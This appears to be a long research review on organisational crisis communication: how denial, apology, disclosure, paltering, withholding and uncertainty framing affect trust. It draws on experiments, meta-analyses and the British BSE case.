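The expected damage determines the response. Denying a crisis means claiming that it did not happen or that the organisation had no part in it. Diminishing it means accepting some responsibility but arguing that the harm is small or that the organisation had little control over the cause. Rebuilding means apologising or compensating victims. The organisation can also remind people of its past good works, but only to supplement these responses.

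| Group | Typical crisis | Response with a clean record | Response with past crises or a bad reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | natural disaster, product tampering, false rumour | safety information and sympathy; denial if the rumour is false | diminish |
| Accidental | technical fault in a product | diminish | rebuild |
| Intentional | human error, knowing misconduct | rebuild | rebuild |

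Under SCCT, an apology is not always the recommended response. Apologies and compensation cost more than excuses, and in some experiments a full apology after an accident protected reputation no better than an excuse combined with sympathy and practical information. An unexpectedly generous response can also make people suspect the crisis is worse than they thought.

### A product accident that becomes misconduct

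Suppose a company sells electric heaters, and twelve of them catch fire because of a faulty thermostat. The company has never had a recall and has an ordinary reputation. SCCT puts technical faults in the accidental group and recommends a diminishing response in this case, such as an excuse. So after telling customers to unplug their heaters, the company says that it could not have foreseen the problem.

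Two months later, a newspaper publishes internal emails showing that managers had seen the thermostat fail in tests a year before the fires and had kept selling the heaters. The public now knows that managers could have prevented the fires, although the number of fires has not changed. Coombs, in *State of Crisis Communication*, defines management misconduct as knowingly breaking the law or placing people at risk, so the crisis now belongs in the intentional group. The company should apologise and compensate the victims.

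The emails also show that the company's excuse was false. Coombs warns that an organisation that denies any part in a crisis suffers more damage if evidence later connects it to the crisis, and notes that some researchers call this a double crisis. An excuse admits more than a denial, but this one included a lie about what managers knew, so it could plausibly cause a second crisis in the same way.

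The example also shows a weakness in SCCT. Under the theory, managers match their response to the blame that people assign, and before the emails came out, people would have treated the fires as an accident. Managers who followed the theory mechanically could therefore have chosen an excuse they knew to be false. Coombs gives safer advice about denial, which he says organisations should avoid even when their responsibility is merely uncertain. By the same reasoning, managers should choose a response they could still defend if everything they knew came out.

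### How much wording can repair

*Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation* (Ma and Zhan, 2016) combined 35 investigations from 24 studies published between January 1990 and March 2015. Blame correlated with reputation at −0.54, so people who blamed an organisation more tended to think considerably worse of it. Using the response recommended by situational crisis communication theory correlated with reputation at only 0.23. Squaring these correlations shows that blame accounts for about 29% of the variation in reputation and the recommended response for about 5%.

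Disclosing first had a benefit of about 0.25 in the pooled experiments by Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues. The benefit of the recommended response is close to that, so choosing the right response has some benefit, at least in experiments.

Researchers cannot assign blame at random, and people who already dislike an organisation may blame it more, so the figure of −0.54 probably overstates how much its reputation would improve if people blamed it less. The smaller figure is also uncertain. Page gives its plausible range as 0.17 to 0.29, but among participants who were not students the correlation was only 0.11, with a range from −0.01 to 0.24, so the recommended response may not have helped at all with this group. The correlation was 0.31 when researchers used Coombs and Holladay's own questionnaire, which is mostly about whether the organisation is honest, and 0.14 when they measured general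 attitudes. Ma and Zhan also found that both main correlations depended on which crisis story researchers chose.

Page then tested the theory on 1,000 people recruited online. They read a story about a potentially deadly building fire that involved either a rumour or misconduct by the organisation. The organisation either denied responsibility or apologised. Some versions also contained safety instructions, and some contained information to help people cope.

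Matching the response to the crisis explained 0.5% of the variation in reputation (a correlation of about 0.07), while safety instructions explained about 14% (a correlation of about 0.37). Matching also had no reliable effect on how much people blamed the organisation. Page describes a similar result from a 2014 experiment by Kim and Sung, in which safety information and help with coping improved 242 students' opinions of a food company more than the choice between denial and apology did.

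Page also found that participants who rated the organisation's message highly, for instance as sincere and responsible, had a much better opinion of the organisation. He concludes that a message's quality matters more than the type of response. That may be true, but people who already consider an organisation honest will naturally find its message sincere.

Other experiments suggest that denial can work better than SCCT predicts. In a 2017 study by Fuoli and colleagues, which Page also describes, 282 students in Sweden read about a company accused of bribery abroad. Even when the evidence was strong, participants thought the company had more integrity and goodwill if it denied the accusation than if it apologised.

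Coombs calls such comparisons a false choice. He thinks an organisation that is at all responsible should not consider denial, because the damage will be worse if its responsibility is later revealed. An experiment that ends straight after the denial cannot measure that damage. His objection doesn't fully explain the Swedish result, since participants had already seen strong evidence of guilt, but it is a good reason not to treat denial as safe.

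In *Reflections on a meta-analysis*, his reply to the meta-analysis, Coombs argues that every theory has limits and that the results help show when SCCT works and when managers have better options. According to Page, he also conceded that these responses would never have a large effect. His reply is reasonable, but it means that following the theory's main practical recommendation brings only a modest benefit. The heater company could not expect a well-chosen apology to undo most of the damage from the emails, because it would not change the fact that managers knew.

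### A record of past crises

Chang and Rim (2026), in *Systemic Attribution Explanation for Negative Crisis Spillover*, explain the adjustment for past crises with a principle that the psychologist Harold Kelley set out in 1973. To infer the cause of someone's behaviour, people ask whether that person repeats it, whether it happens only in particular circumstances, and whether others do it too. For example, a teacher will blame a student who is late every day, but will suspect the traffic if the whole class is late. Repeated crises likewise suggest that the cause lies within the organisation.

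In 2004, Coombs tested how past crises affect blame and reputation, using 321 students and other members of the community. Each read about workplace violence, product tampering, or a recall or accident caused by a technical fault. The organisation in the story had a history of crises, no such history, or an unknown history. Page reports that a history of crises increased blame and lowered reputation, even when the organisation was a victim.

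Coombs and Holladay found in 2001 that a bad record increased both blame and damage to reputation. In slides published by the Institute for Public Relations (2013), Coombs calls this the Velcro effect, because new blame sticks to such an organisation. The effect may give companies a further reason to conceal small accidents, since an accident nobody hears about does not count against them in the next crisis. But if the earlier accident emerges during that crisis, the company must answer for both.

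Eaddy and Jin (2018), in *Crisis history tellers matter*, varied an organisation's crisis history and who told people about it. When the media recounted the history, participants thought the organisation had more control over the current crisis, and a negative history from the media made them angrier. A positive history did not guarantee leniency. The study split 174 students across nine versions of the story, so each version had only about 19 readers, too few to detect small differences.

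### A good reputation as a shield or a burden

Suppose a crisis lowers an ordinary company's reputation by two points on a seven-point scale. If every company loses the same amount, one that starts at 6 will fall to 4 and one that starts at 4 will fall to 2. Researchers call this a carryover effect, since the company with the better reputation keeps its lead. With a halo effect, the company at 6 loses less than two points because people judge the crisis more mildly. That company could instead lose more than two points, because people expected more of it.

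Zavyalova, Pfarrer and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation as a Benefit and a Burden?*, report that earlier studies disagree about whether a good reputation reduces the damage or adds to it. Some find that it provides goodwill, and others that it attracts attention and makes the disappointment worse.

In 2006, Coombs and Holladay tested for a halo effect, in which a good prior reputation protects a company in a crisis, using 150 students and stories about Disney and Walmart. They used only students who had rated the company at least 4 out of 7 beforehand. According to Page, changing the crisis from an accidental to an intentional type did not produce the increase in blame that SCCT predicts for these well-liked companies, but the halo did not consistently protect their reputations. Coombs and Holladay themselves concluded nearly the opposite, that the halo protected reputation directly rather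 than by reducing blame, and only for companies with very good reputations. Because these readings of the same experiments differ so much, it is hard to say how the halo works.

A later experiment by Page and Carolyn Lin gives clearer evidence. According to UConn Today's *When Navigating a Timeline Full of Crises*, 406 people read about a fictional drug company that had brought COVID vaccines to underserved communities, had contaminated groundwater, or had done neither. All then learned that the company had spent decades selling baby powder with cancer-causing ingredients. Page and Lin found a halo effect, in which a good record led people to see the company as more virtuous and the crisis as less offensive. They found no carryover effect from a bad record.

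This protected the company, but the baby powder was equally dangerous in every version. A public that trusts a company may therefore underestimate a danger the company reveals. The participants had just read about the company's good works, so the effect could be weaker when people learn of them years before a crisis.

Different kinds of good reputation seem to have different effects in real crises. *Well Known or Well Liked?* analyses 126 crises at listed companies in China between 2008 and 2014. Being well liked protected a company's market value at the start of a crisis, while being well known could make the loss worse. Being liked helped more when people thought the company bore little responsibility. Goodwill would therefore protect the heater company most while the fires looked like an accident, and less after the emails came out.

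Severity may have a different effect from blame. *A company's good reputation can be a bad thing* (2007) describes research by Michelle Roehm and Michael Brady on product and service failures. Consumers sometimes rated strong brands below weak ones after a failure, but strong brands did better when the failure was severe. This does not conflict with the Chinese evidence, because a severe failure may still be an accident.

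A good reputation can also affect different groups in opposite ways. US universities received fewer applications after murders on campus between 2001 and 2009, and the drop was larger at universities that appeared in rankings. The share of alumni who donated rose after the murders, but only at ranked universities. People who already felt attached to a respected university seem to have responded by supporting it, while prospective students could apply elsewhere.

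Matt Tidwell compared several years of scores for a handful of large companies in two commercial reputation surveys, before and after crises including Volkswagen's emissions scandal, Toyota's recalls over accelerator defects and Target's data breach. The University of Kansas' *Corporations with strong reputations don't recover as quickly from PR crises* reports that about half never returned to their previous scores, and the rest took about two years on average.

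All of Tidwell's companies had good reputations beforehand, so his comparison cannot show whether companies with bad reputations recover faster or slower. A company that starts with a high score also has to rise further to get back to it. The results show that a good reputation doesn't guarantee a quick recovery.

### Who gains from disclosing first

Reputation also seems to affect how much a company gains by disclosing its own bad news. Fennis and Stroebe found that companies with poor reputations suffered considerably less damage when they disclosed the news themselves than when a third party exposed it. For companies with good reputations, it made no detectable difference who revealed the news.

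The honesty explanation for self-disclosure predicts this pattern. People expect a disreputable company to hide its faults, so a confession gives them a reason to think better of it, whereas they already expect candour from a respected company. A halo could also produce the pattern by limiting the damage to a good company even when someone else exposes it. In either case, the companies the public trusts most would gain the least trust from disclosing first.

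That conclusion needs more evidence. *Should the shady steal thunder?* (Beldad and colleagues, 2018) also varied the company's prior reputation, but its experiment had only 273 participants. If equal numbers read each version, the margin of error for the difference in benefit between companies with good and bad reputations would be about 0.5 standard deviations, as large as the whole benefit of disclosure in the pooled estimate from Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues. The experiment could therefore easily miss a real difference, or find one by chance. Both experiments also leave out secrets that are never discovered. Even if a respected company gains little by confessing rather than being exposed, it may lose a great deal by confessing to something nobody would have discovered.

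### When another organisation has the crisis

People may also blame organisations that had nothing to do with a crisis. Hua, Wu and Niu (2026), in *No Organization Is an Island*, tested this spillover on 422 people, who read about an uninvolved organisation that had once had a crisis of its own. That earlier crisis was either recent or distant, and either similar to the new one or different. The organisation responded by promoting its good qualities or by explaining how it differed from the one in crisis.

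An older crisis led to less blame, less anger and more sympathy, and so to a better reputation, as SCCT predicts. Explaining the difference worked better than self-promotion. A similar past crisis left the organisation with a better reputation than a dissimilar one, although SCCT treats similar crises as a reason for more blame. Hua and colleagues suggest that people spread the blame more widely when a problem appears to affect a whole industry. Every version gave the organisation a past crisis, so the experiment does not show that a similar past crisis is better than a clean record.

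Chang and Rim studied what happens to trust in the whole industry. In their first experiment, 209 people read that BrightMingle, a fictional solar panel maker, had advertised its panels as 32% efficient when they were only 13% efficient. Some first read that the company had done this repeatedly, and others first read that the practice was common throughout the industry.

Compared with people who read only about the latest case, those who knew of BrightMingle's record rated similar problems at other companies about half a point less likely on a seven-point scale. Those who had read that the practice was common rated them about half a point more likely. Trust in the industry was about 0.4 points lower among people who had read that the practice was common and about 0.2 points higher among those who knew of BrightMingle's record, but by a rough calculation, either difference could be due to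 chance. A second experiment, on a failure of ability instead of integrity, supported the same overall explanation.

The two papers are compatible, because people may blame each company less for a common problem while trusting the whole industry less. This could weaken a single company's reason to disclose a danger that its competitors share, since they would bear some of the loss of trust. Ratings of invented companies can't show how large that loss would be in practice. Sales and share prices after real scandals are better evidence.

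Wang and Laufer (2025) extend the study of spillover to generative AI and identify five types of crisis in that field that can spread from one organisation to others in the same sector. If the experiments on solar panels apply to AI, concealment by one developer would harm other developers less when that developer has a long record of concealment than when the public believes concealment is normal in the industry.

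## How discovered deception damages trust

None of the self-disclosure experiments above includes an organisation that had first assured people there was nothing to worry about. To find out how much such a lie adds to the damage, researchers need to compare two groups that experience the same bad conduct, only one of which is also lied to. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) made this comparison in a game with real money.

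### A game with a dishonest partner

The 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds, each with an anonymous partner. In each round, the participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to the partner. If the participant passed it, the money tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to give back. Passing measures trust because the participant gives up a guaranteed $6 in the hope of getting more.

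The partner was fictional, and the researchers had fixed its choices in advance. It returned nothing in rounds 1 and 2 and $9 in every later round. Participants learned of these choices even when they had kept their money, so they all saw the same two bad rounds followed by fair ones.

The conditions differed only in the messages participants received. Before round 1, half of the participants received a handwritten note that read, "If you pass to me I'll return $12 to you." Before round 2, they received another, promising to "really return $12 this time". The other half received no notes. Before round 3, some participants in each half received a promise that the partner would always return $9, some received an apology for the first two rounds, some received both, and some received neither.

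Schweitzer and colleagues report what each pair earned, from which one can work out how often participants passed. A pair earns $18 between them when the participant passes and $6 when the participant does not, so

share who passed = (average joint earnings − 6) / 12

The table gives the results. Its "long run" columns show where the researchers' statistical model predicts passing would have levelled off if the partner had kept returning $9.

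| Message before round 3 | Rounds 3–6, not deceived | Rounds 3–6, deceived | Long run, not deceived | Long run, deceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 36% | 89% | 52% |
| Promise | 86% | 47% | 90% | 60% |
| Apology | 62% | 39% | 92% | 58% |
| Promise and apology | 79% | 50% | 86% | 73% |

Among participants who received no message before round 3, the deceived group was as willing to pass in that round as the other group. The deceived group became less willing than the other only after the partner began to behave well. The researchers estimated the gap at 15 percentage points in round 4, 30 in round 5 and 36 in round 6. The deception seems to have damaged trust mainly by making the partner's later good behavior less convincing.

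Deception also made promises less convincing. A promise raised passing in round 3 by 58 points among participants who had not been deceived, but by only about 7 points among those who had. An apology alone had no detectable effect on either group. The apology did not mention the lie and offered no explanation or repayment, and Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a fuller one might have worked better.

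The researchers conclude that trust harmed by deception never fully recovers, even after a promise, an apology and consistently fair conduct. That is a strong claim to base on seven rounds. Among participants who received no later message, the predicted long-run gap between those who were deceived and those who were not is 37 points, with a margin of error of about 33 points. The gap is smaller among those who received both the promise and the apology. The final questionnaire supports the claim better. Participants who had received both messages rated the partner's trustworthiness at 2.64 out of 7 if the partner had lied to them and 4.85 if it had not, even though the partner had by then behaved fairly five times in a row.

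Part of the difference may come from lost money. About two-thirds of the deceived participants passed in the first two rounds, compared with 45% of the others, so more of them lost their $6. Deception outside the laboratory often leads to losses too, since people who believe a false reassurance take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

Averaged over all the versions, a partner who lied would have earned about $7 more than one who stayed silent in the first two rounds but about $10 less in the next four, a net loss. But every lie in this game was discovered within minutes, and a liar who is never caught keeps the gain. The game also made trust easier to regain than it often is in practice, because participants had to keep watching the partner, whereas customers who leave a company may never notice that it has improved.

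### Incompetence and dishonesty

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) offers a reason why lies do such lasting damage. People know that skilled workers sometimes fail, so they treat one failure as weak evidence of incompetence and one impressive success as strong evidence of skill. When they judge honesty, they give more weight to bad behavior than to good. Dishonest people behave honestly when it suits them, so one honest act proves little. But people assume that an honest person would never cheat, so they regard someone who embezzles once as an embezzler for years.

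This suggests that an apology should work better after a failure of competence than after a failure of integrity. Someone who apologizes admits guilt and promises to improve, and people more readily believe that someone will learn a skill than that a cheat will become honest.

Kim and colleagues tested this on 200 students, who played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. They watched a video of a job interview in which the recruiter said the applicant's previous employer had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's capital gains, either on purpose or because she did not know the tax rules. The applicant then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

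When a job candidate was accused of ignorance, participants rated her integrity at 5.32 out of 7 after an apology and 4.27 after a denial. When she was accused of deliberate cheating, the ratings were 2.73 after an apology and 4.39 after a denial. Participants' willingness to hire her followed the same pattern.

### When the denial proves false

In a second experiment, 444 students watched the same interviews and then read a ruling by the state accountancy board. When the board cleared the applicant, students rated her higher if she had denied the accusation. The table shows the average ratings when the board found her guilty.

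| Accusation | Her response | Integrity | Willingness to hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of the rules | apology | 4.60 | 4.21 |
| Ignorance of the rules | denial | 2.62 | 2.85 |
| Deliberate cheating | apology | 2.63 | 4.07 |
| Deliberate cheating | denial | 2.72 | 2.82 |

When an applicant falsely denied an honest mistake, her perceived integrity fell by two points, and she seemed as dishonest as an applicant who had cheated on purpose. The heater company's false excuse could damage its perceived integrity in the same way, even if its managers had only misjudged the thermostat.

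For the applicant who had cheated, the false denial did not lower perceived integrity any further. Kim and colleagues note that she lost almost nothing on most of their measures, and warn that judging people this way rewards lying. But willingness to hire her fell by 1.25 points, and of the five measures, that is the closest to a decision to rely on her.

The two experiments together allow a rough estimate of when a guilty person gains by denying. While the accusation of cheating remained unproven, denial raised willingness to hire by 0.88 points compared with an apology. Once the board had found her guilty, denial lowered it by 1.25. If p is the chance that guilt will be proved, denial and apology come out equal when

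(1 − p) × 0.88 = p × 1.25

which gives p ≈ 0.41. A cheat who cared only about getting the job would do better to deny if the chance of proof was below about 41%. The figure is very uncertain, since it combines separate samples and the board let the applicant keep her licence. After an honest mistake there is no such temptation, because an apology did better whether or not anyone proved her guilt.

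An accused person can also decline to comment instead of apologising or denying the accusation. In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) tested this response in two experiments with participants from two countries and found that it worked poorly for both kinds of accusation. Like an apology, it does not dispel the suspicion of guilt, and like a denial, it gives no sign that the person will change.

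### Evidence on organisations

There is some evidence that companies face the same pattern as job applicants. In an experiment by Fuoli and colleagues on a company accused of bribery, denial also worked better than apology. They write that research on individuals has consistently found the same after failures of integrity. In a 2025 paper on organisational apologies, Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi cite studies in which failures of integrity damaged trust more than failures of competence did, and apologies repaired less of the damage. *An Empirical Examination of Organisational Trust Recovery* found that apology and denial were the most effective of six approaches to regaining customers' trust, but it relied on correlations, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments.

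### True statements that mislead

An organisation can also deceive people without saying anything false. Suppose a manager expects flat sales next year but answers a request for a forecast by saying that sales have grown steadily for ten years. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. It is an obvious way to downplay a risk, and people who do it can tell themselves that they did not lie.

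In one experiment, 80 students played a landowner negotiating face to face with a buyer, who was working for the researchers. The land was worth much more for commercial development than for housing, and the buyer secretly planned to develop it commercially. When the owner asked about the buyer's plans, the buyer told the truth, lied, or answered that the firm had only developed residential property before.

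| Buyer's answer | Owners who believed the plan was commercial | Lowest price owners would accept | Honesty rating after the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 5.99 |
| True but misleading | 8% | $46.5 million | 2.98 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.32 |

Before the owners learned of the buyer's real plan, all three groups trusted the buyer about equally. Afterwards, trust fell by 1.85 points on a seven-point scale among owners the buyer had misled with a true statement and by 2.24 among those told a lie. Both groups also became much less willing to negotiate with the buyer again.

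Rogers and colleagues conclude that paltering harms a reputation about as much as lying does. An online version with 155 people gave similar results, with trust ratings of 2.54 after paltering, 2.18 after a lie and 3.54 after an honest answer. In both studies, people trusted the palterer slightly more than the liar. The samples are too small to tell whether this advantage is real, but any advantage is much smaller than the loss of trust from misleading people at all.

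People who palter tend not to expect this reaction. In a further experiment with 98 pairs, buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers they misled rated the buyers' honesty at 2.8. Participants in another study considered paltering less ethical when it answered a direct question than when it was unprompted. A misleading reply to a regulator's question may therefore harm an organisation more than the same words in a brochure.

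One of the five authors is Francesca Gino, whose data in other papers have been questioned. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* asked the other four where this paper's data came from. Three replied that Gino had helped collect data only for a survey of executives, and the fourth did not know. None of the results above rely on that survey.

### Withholding information

Withholding information can also damage trust, at least when people notice it. In *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (2016), John, Barasz and Norton report seven experiments on people who withheld personal information. Others judged them harshly, mainly because withholding it made them seem less trustworthy. The people who withheld information did not foresee this. In one experiment, according to Discover, participants who played employers preferred a job candidate who admitted to using drugs over one who left the question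 unanswered.

These experiments test refusals that the audience can see. When a company conceals a danger, the public usually sees no refusal because nobody knows to ask. The results therefore apply best to a company that declines to answer a question or publishes a report with an obvious gap. Even then, companies may fare differently from individuals. Harvard Magazine's *The Company We Keep* compares this research with a second study and notes surprising differences between the harm people and businesses suffer when they withhold information.

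The closest evidence on silence that comes to light later is from the trust game. The partner who sent no notes took all the money without warning, yet participants trusted that partner again far more readily than the one who had lied. By analogy, an organisation that stayed silent about a danger should regain trust more readily than one that denied it. But the silent partner had not obviously hidden anything, so the result probably understates how much a deliberate cover-up would damage trust.

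### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

Risk perception researchers have long held that trust is fragile. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. In his data on nuclear energy, negative events affected people's reported trust much more than positive events did. Bad events are more visible than good ones, get more coverage, and seem more credible. Slovic saw the resulting distrust as a side effect of participatory democracy, amplified by technological and social change, rather than a result of public ignorance or irrationality.

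Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same asymmetry in a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. They also considered what people already believed. Someone who dislikes a technology may give more weight to bad news about it, so part of the asymmetry could reflect existing opinion. The result also depends on which events researchers choose. Evidence of a cover-up will have more effect than a report of a routine inspection, and it is hard to say what good news would be as significant as a cover-up.

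The experiments on deception also suggest that Slovic's asymmetry principle describes discovered dishonesty better than bad news in general. If Kim and colleagues are right, the asymmetry should hold for honesty but reverse for competence, where one success outweighs one failure. In the trust game, participants who had lost out to a selfish but silent partner recovered most of their trust within a few rounds.

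Existing trust can also outlast bad news. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys about the nuclear power and food industries, in which people's reactions to news depended both on whether it was good or bad and on how much they already trusted the industry. This finding resembles the halo effect described in the previous section, and suggests that a distrusted organisation may get little credit even for good news that is true.

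## Candid and reassuring messages about uncertain risks

The politician's prohibited donation and the tax accountant's false return had already happened before anyone spoke about them. Organisations also have to speak about dangers that may never materialise, such as a rare side effect or a cattle disease that might spread to people. They often cannot stay silent, because the public knows enough to ask whether the product is safe, so they must choose between candour and reassurance. Reassurance is tempting because it does the speaker no harm if the danger never appears, whereas a candid warning may drive people away at once.

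### Vaccine messages in Denmark and the United States

Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, tested this choice on more than 13,000 people, about half Danes and half Americans. Some participants read a vague and reassuring description of a hypothetical vaccine. According to Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, this description called the vaccine "sufficiently effective" and its side effects "acceptable". Other participants read specific facts about the vaccine, which were either favourable or unfavourable. An unfavourable fact might be that it was less safe than a flu vaccine.

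Unfavourable facts about a vaccine made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase willingness, and it lowered trust in the authorities and increased belief in conspiracy theories. Stedtnitz and colleagues note that the unfavourable facts reduced willingness only slightly more than the vague description did. An authority with bad news would therefore have gained very little by being vague.

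In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Michael Bang Petersen argues that people who hesitate because of an unfavourable fact have a reason for hesitating, so authorities can still explain why the vaccine is worth taking. He argues that vague messages instead make people hesitate because they suspect someone is misleading them, which is harder to answer. This is plausible, but it is his interpretation of the results.

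*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports similar findings from a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID vaccines. Almost 35% said that statements by scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of that group felt that key information was missing. But people who already dislike vaccines may blame the messages for an opinion they would have held anyway.

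Readers in the Danish and American experiments could also tell that the reassurance was vague, because it called side effects "acceptable" without saying what they were. A dishonest authority could instead have invented a specific, favourable figure. Favourable facts did increase support for the vaccine, so a convincing lie presumably would have too, until someone discovered it. The experiments are therefore better evidence against vague reassurance than against confident lies.

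### Stating uncertainty in numbers or words

Being candid about a possible danger usually includes admitting how little anyone knows about it, which officials often fear makes them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested that fear in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, using four online experiments with 4,249 participants in total.

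In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One version of the unemployment text gave only an estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. Another added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of the range, a third added that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives average trust in this experiment on a seven-point scale, followed by the effects pooled across all four experiments, as Cohen's d.

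| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers | Pooled effect on trust in the number | Pooled effect on trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 | | |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Estimate with uncertainty in words | 3.51 | 4.19 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Expressing uncertainty as a numerical range slightly reduced trust in the number and had no detectable effect on trust in the people who produced it. Expressing it in words reduced both kinds of trust more, perhaps because readers told only that a figure could be higher or lower cannot tell by how much. One experiment used migration figures, a contested subject in Britain. People with negative attitudes to immigration had less trust in the figures to begin with, but they reacted to the uncertainty no differently from other participants.

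Van der Bles and colleagues then tested the range in a live BBC News article about the unemployment rate. The 1,531 readers who answered the survey noticed the extra uncertainty, but it did not detectably change their trust in the figure or in the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar result from a larger experiment on COVID statistics, with 10,519 participants. The range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but had no effect on trust in its source.

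Statisticians can calculate a range for unemployment because they know how they drew the sample. There may be no data for calculating a range for a danger that has never occurred, so the speaker has to describe the uncertainty in words, which reduced trust more than numerical ranges did. AI developers who warn of catastrophe are often in this position.

Adding uncertainty to a message does not always make it more candid. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, changed its wording on vaccines and autism to emphasise uncertainty instead of the scientific consensus. Research on vaccines and autism is fairly clear, so the new wording exaggerated the doubt. The University of Copenhagen (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read different versions of the agency's information. LISAvienna reports that the new wording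 reduced their trust in the CDC.

### When later evidence contradicts the message

Most of these experiments end as soon as people have read the message, before events can prove it wrong. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, also tested what happens when the message turns out to be wrong. In November 2020 they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID vaccine. In the certain version, the representative confirmed that the vaccine was 60% effective and would significantly reduce infections. In the uncertain version, the representative said that the vaccine was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. Everyone then read that the most reliable research put the figure nearer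 to 40%.

After the announcement, the two groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated. After the new research, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among those who had heard the certain version, and that group ended up less trusting (d = 0.34). Its willingness to be vaccinated also fell further. The difference in trust corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17, somewhat smaller than the advantage of confession over exposure in the pooled experiments by Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues.

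The cautious announcement protected some trust even though it was also wrong, since 40% lies outside its range. The two versions differed in several ways, so the benefit may have come from the range, the explanation or the more modest promises. The representative may also have believed the 60% figure, and the damage would probably have been greater if people had learned that the government knew the true figure.

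In December 2020, Stedtnitz and colleagues gave British participants, from a sample of 2,165, an estimate of either the effectiveness or the safety of a hypothetical vaccine. They varied only whether the estimate appeared alone, with a range, or with a range and an explanation of why nobody could be more exact. Neither version with a range made people less willing to be vaccinated. The explained range did make the vaccine seem slightly less safe, by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale, perhaps because the explanation mentioned that side effects could appear later.

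Participants then learned that the vaccine had performed at the bad end of the range. For example, serious side effects had affected 6 people in 10,000 instead of the estimated 2. People who had seen a range for effectiveness were now more willing to be vaccinated than those who had seen only the estimate. The result for safety was similar but not quite statistically significant. The range may have helped because people who had seen one were more likely to say they had expected the bad news. Stedtnitz and colleagues did not measure trust in the speaker.

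### British reassurances about mad cow disease

British officials spent years reassuring the public about bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease of cattle. As health secretary, Stephen Dorrell said there was "no conceivable risk from beef", which he later admitted was a mistake, according to the BBC's *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE* (2000). *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD* (2003) recounts that two Chief Medical Officers also wrongly gave the impression that eating beef carried no risk. The government's scientific advisers expressed "a high degree of confidence" that beef in the shops was safe.

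On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably spread to humans, in whom it causes the fatal variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. An inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips reported in October 2000, and a minister read parts of its summary to Parliament (Hansard, 2000). The inquiry concluded that the government had not lied. It found that ministers believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. But it called the campaign of reassurance a mistake, and found that the public felt betrayed after the announcement and lost confidence in what the government said about risk.

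Britain also minimized the risk from mad cow disease to protect its beef exports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*. The inquiry found that many officials could see the potential danger but felt "in their heart of hearts" that it would never happen. It recommended that advisory committees not water down their assessments for fear of alarming people, The Independent reports.

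If officials sincerely misjudged the risk, this was a failure of competence, which people should forgive more readily than dishonesty if Kim and colleagues are right. But the public reacted as though they had been deceived. Nearly five years after the announcement, a member of Parliament said that farmers and victims' families still felt "bitterly betrayed" (Hansard, 2001). One likely reason is that officials had, according to The Irish Times' *Ministers, civil servants misled public on dangers*, repeatedly said that beef was safe without explaining that the disease might spread to people. When people later learn that officials considered a possibility and didn't mention it, they may not care that the officials thought it remote.

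The case cannot show how much the reassurance itself reduced trust. In 1996 people also learned that food they had eaten for years might kill them, which would have reduced their trust even in a government that had warned them. The experiment by Batteux and colleagues separates the two effects better, because both groups received the same bad news and only the earlier message differed. But its participants had much less at stake, because the vaccine was imaginary.

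### When disclosure itself lowers trust

Candour does not always increase trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) examines trust in people who admit to using AI in their work. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, participants consistently placed less trust in people who disclosed their use of AI, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. AZ Big Media reports that disclosure lowered trust by 16% for a professor, 18% for a firm that used AI in its advertisements and 20% for a graphic designer.

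Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use reduced trust even when the disclosure was reworded or mandatory, or when the audience had been told about the AI use beforehand. Trust fell less among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it still fell.

They also tested what happens when someone else reveals the AI use, and describe the results in an article for the University of Arizona. People who used AI kept the most trust if they said nothing and nobody found out, less if they disclosed it, and least if someone else exposed them. Most experiments on stealing thunder leave out this three-way comparison, but Kotowski found the same order in the courtroom and political studies.

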